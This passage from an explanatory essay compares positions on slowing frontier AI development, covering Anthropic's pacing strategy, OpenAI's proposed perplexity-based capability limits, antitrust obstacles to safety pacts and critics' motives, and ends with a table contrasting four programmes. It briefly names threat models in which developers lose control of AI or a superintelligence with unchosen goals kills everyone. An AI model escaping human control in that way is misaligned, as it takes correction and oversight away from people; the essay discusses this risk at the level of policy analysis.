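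The delay is small compared with the acceleration it is meant to manage. Weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had contrasted Amodei's appeal with the finding that his company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. At that pace, a company that lost six weeks every year would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The feedback that Amodei warns about comes partly from Anthropic's decision to have Claude do so much of its research.

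Mowshowitz (2026) takes this criticism further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful methods can succeed so that competitors copy them. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore also racing to superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are far from good enough. The early Singularitarians likewise hurried to build a dangerous machine because they trusted themselves more than whoever might come next.

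On the same day, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The early Singularitarians had wanted no limit on how intelligent AI became.

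OpenAI suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. The measure is simple and unlikely to reward a model for being charming, but limits based on it would be uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. A company can also make a model far more useful, and more dangerous, by training it to act as an agent or giving it better tools, without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

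OpenAI did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. It said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Companies cannot easily solve this by agreeing on shared limits, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), three lawyers suggest how companies can reduce that risk. A law that bound every company would avoid it.

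Critics suspect the companies of wanting such a law for their own benefit. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories because each better model costs much more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that protection from competitors is the motive, since companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is loud and public. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, also has an interest, because his company Nvidia sells AI chips. None of these motives shows whether the danger is real, but they are a good reason to want evaluators whom the companies do not choose or pay.

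### Four programmes compared

The column for the laboratories describes Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have set out their views most fully. Meta's position is different.

| Question | Early Singularitarians | MIRI today | Leading laboratories | Effective accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Superintelligence exists and everyone shares in what follows. | Nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. | AI brings great benefits and people stay in control. | Civilisation keeps growing and uses ever more energy. |
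| What is the main danger? | A nanotechnological war comes first. From 2001, a badly designed AI is also a danger. | A superintelligence with goals nobody chose kills everyone. | Developers lose control of AI, or people misuse it. | Regulation holds back progress or concentrates power. |
| Who should act? | A few programmers and their supporters. | Governments, under pressure from the public. | AI companies, with outside evaluators and, for Anthropic, Congress. | Companies and investors in a free market. |
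| Does speed help? | Yes, because it wins the race with nanotechnology and saves lives. | No. | It helps a careful company stay ahead, but the present pace is too fast. | Yes, almost always. |
| What role do governments have? | They should leave AI research alone but stop dangerous technologies from spreading. | They should agree on a worldwide halt and enforce it. | Anthropic wants a regulator that can forbid a release. OpenAI wants common standards but has not said who should enforce them. | As small a role as possible. |
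| Does the argument need an explosion? | Largely, because the plan relied on a seed AI improving itself. | No, though an explosion would leave less time to react. | No, though the case for a speed limit depends on AI speeding up AI research. | No. |
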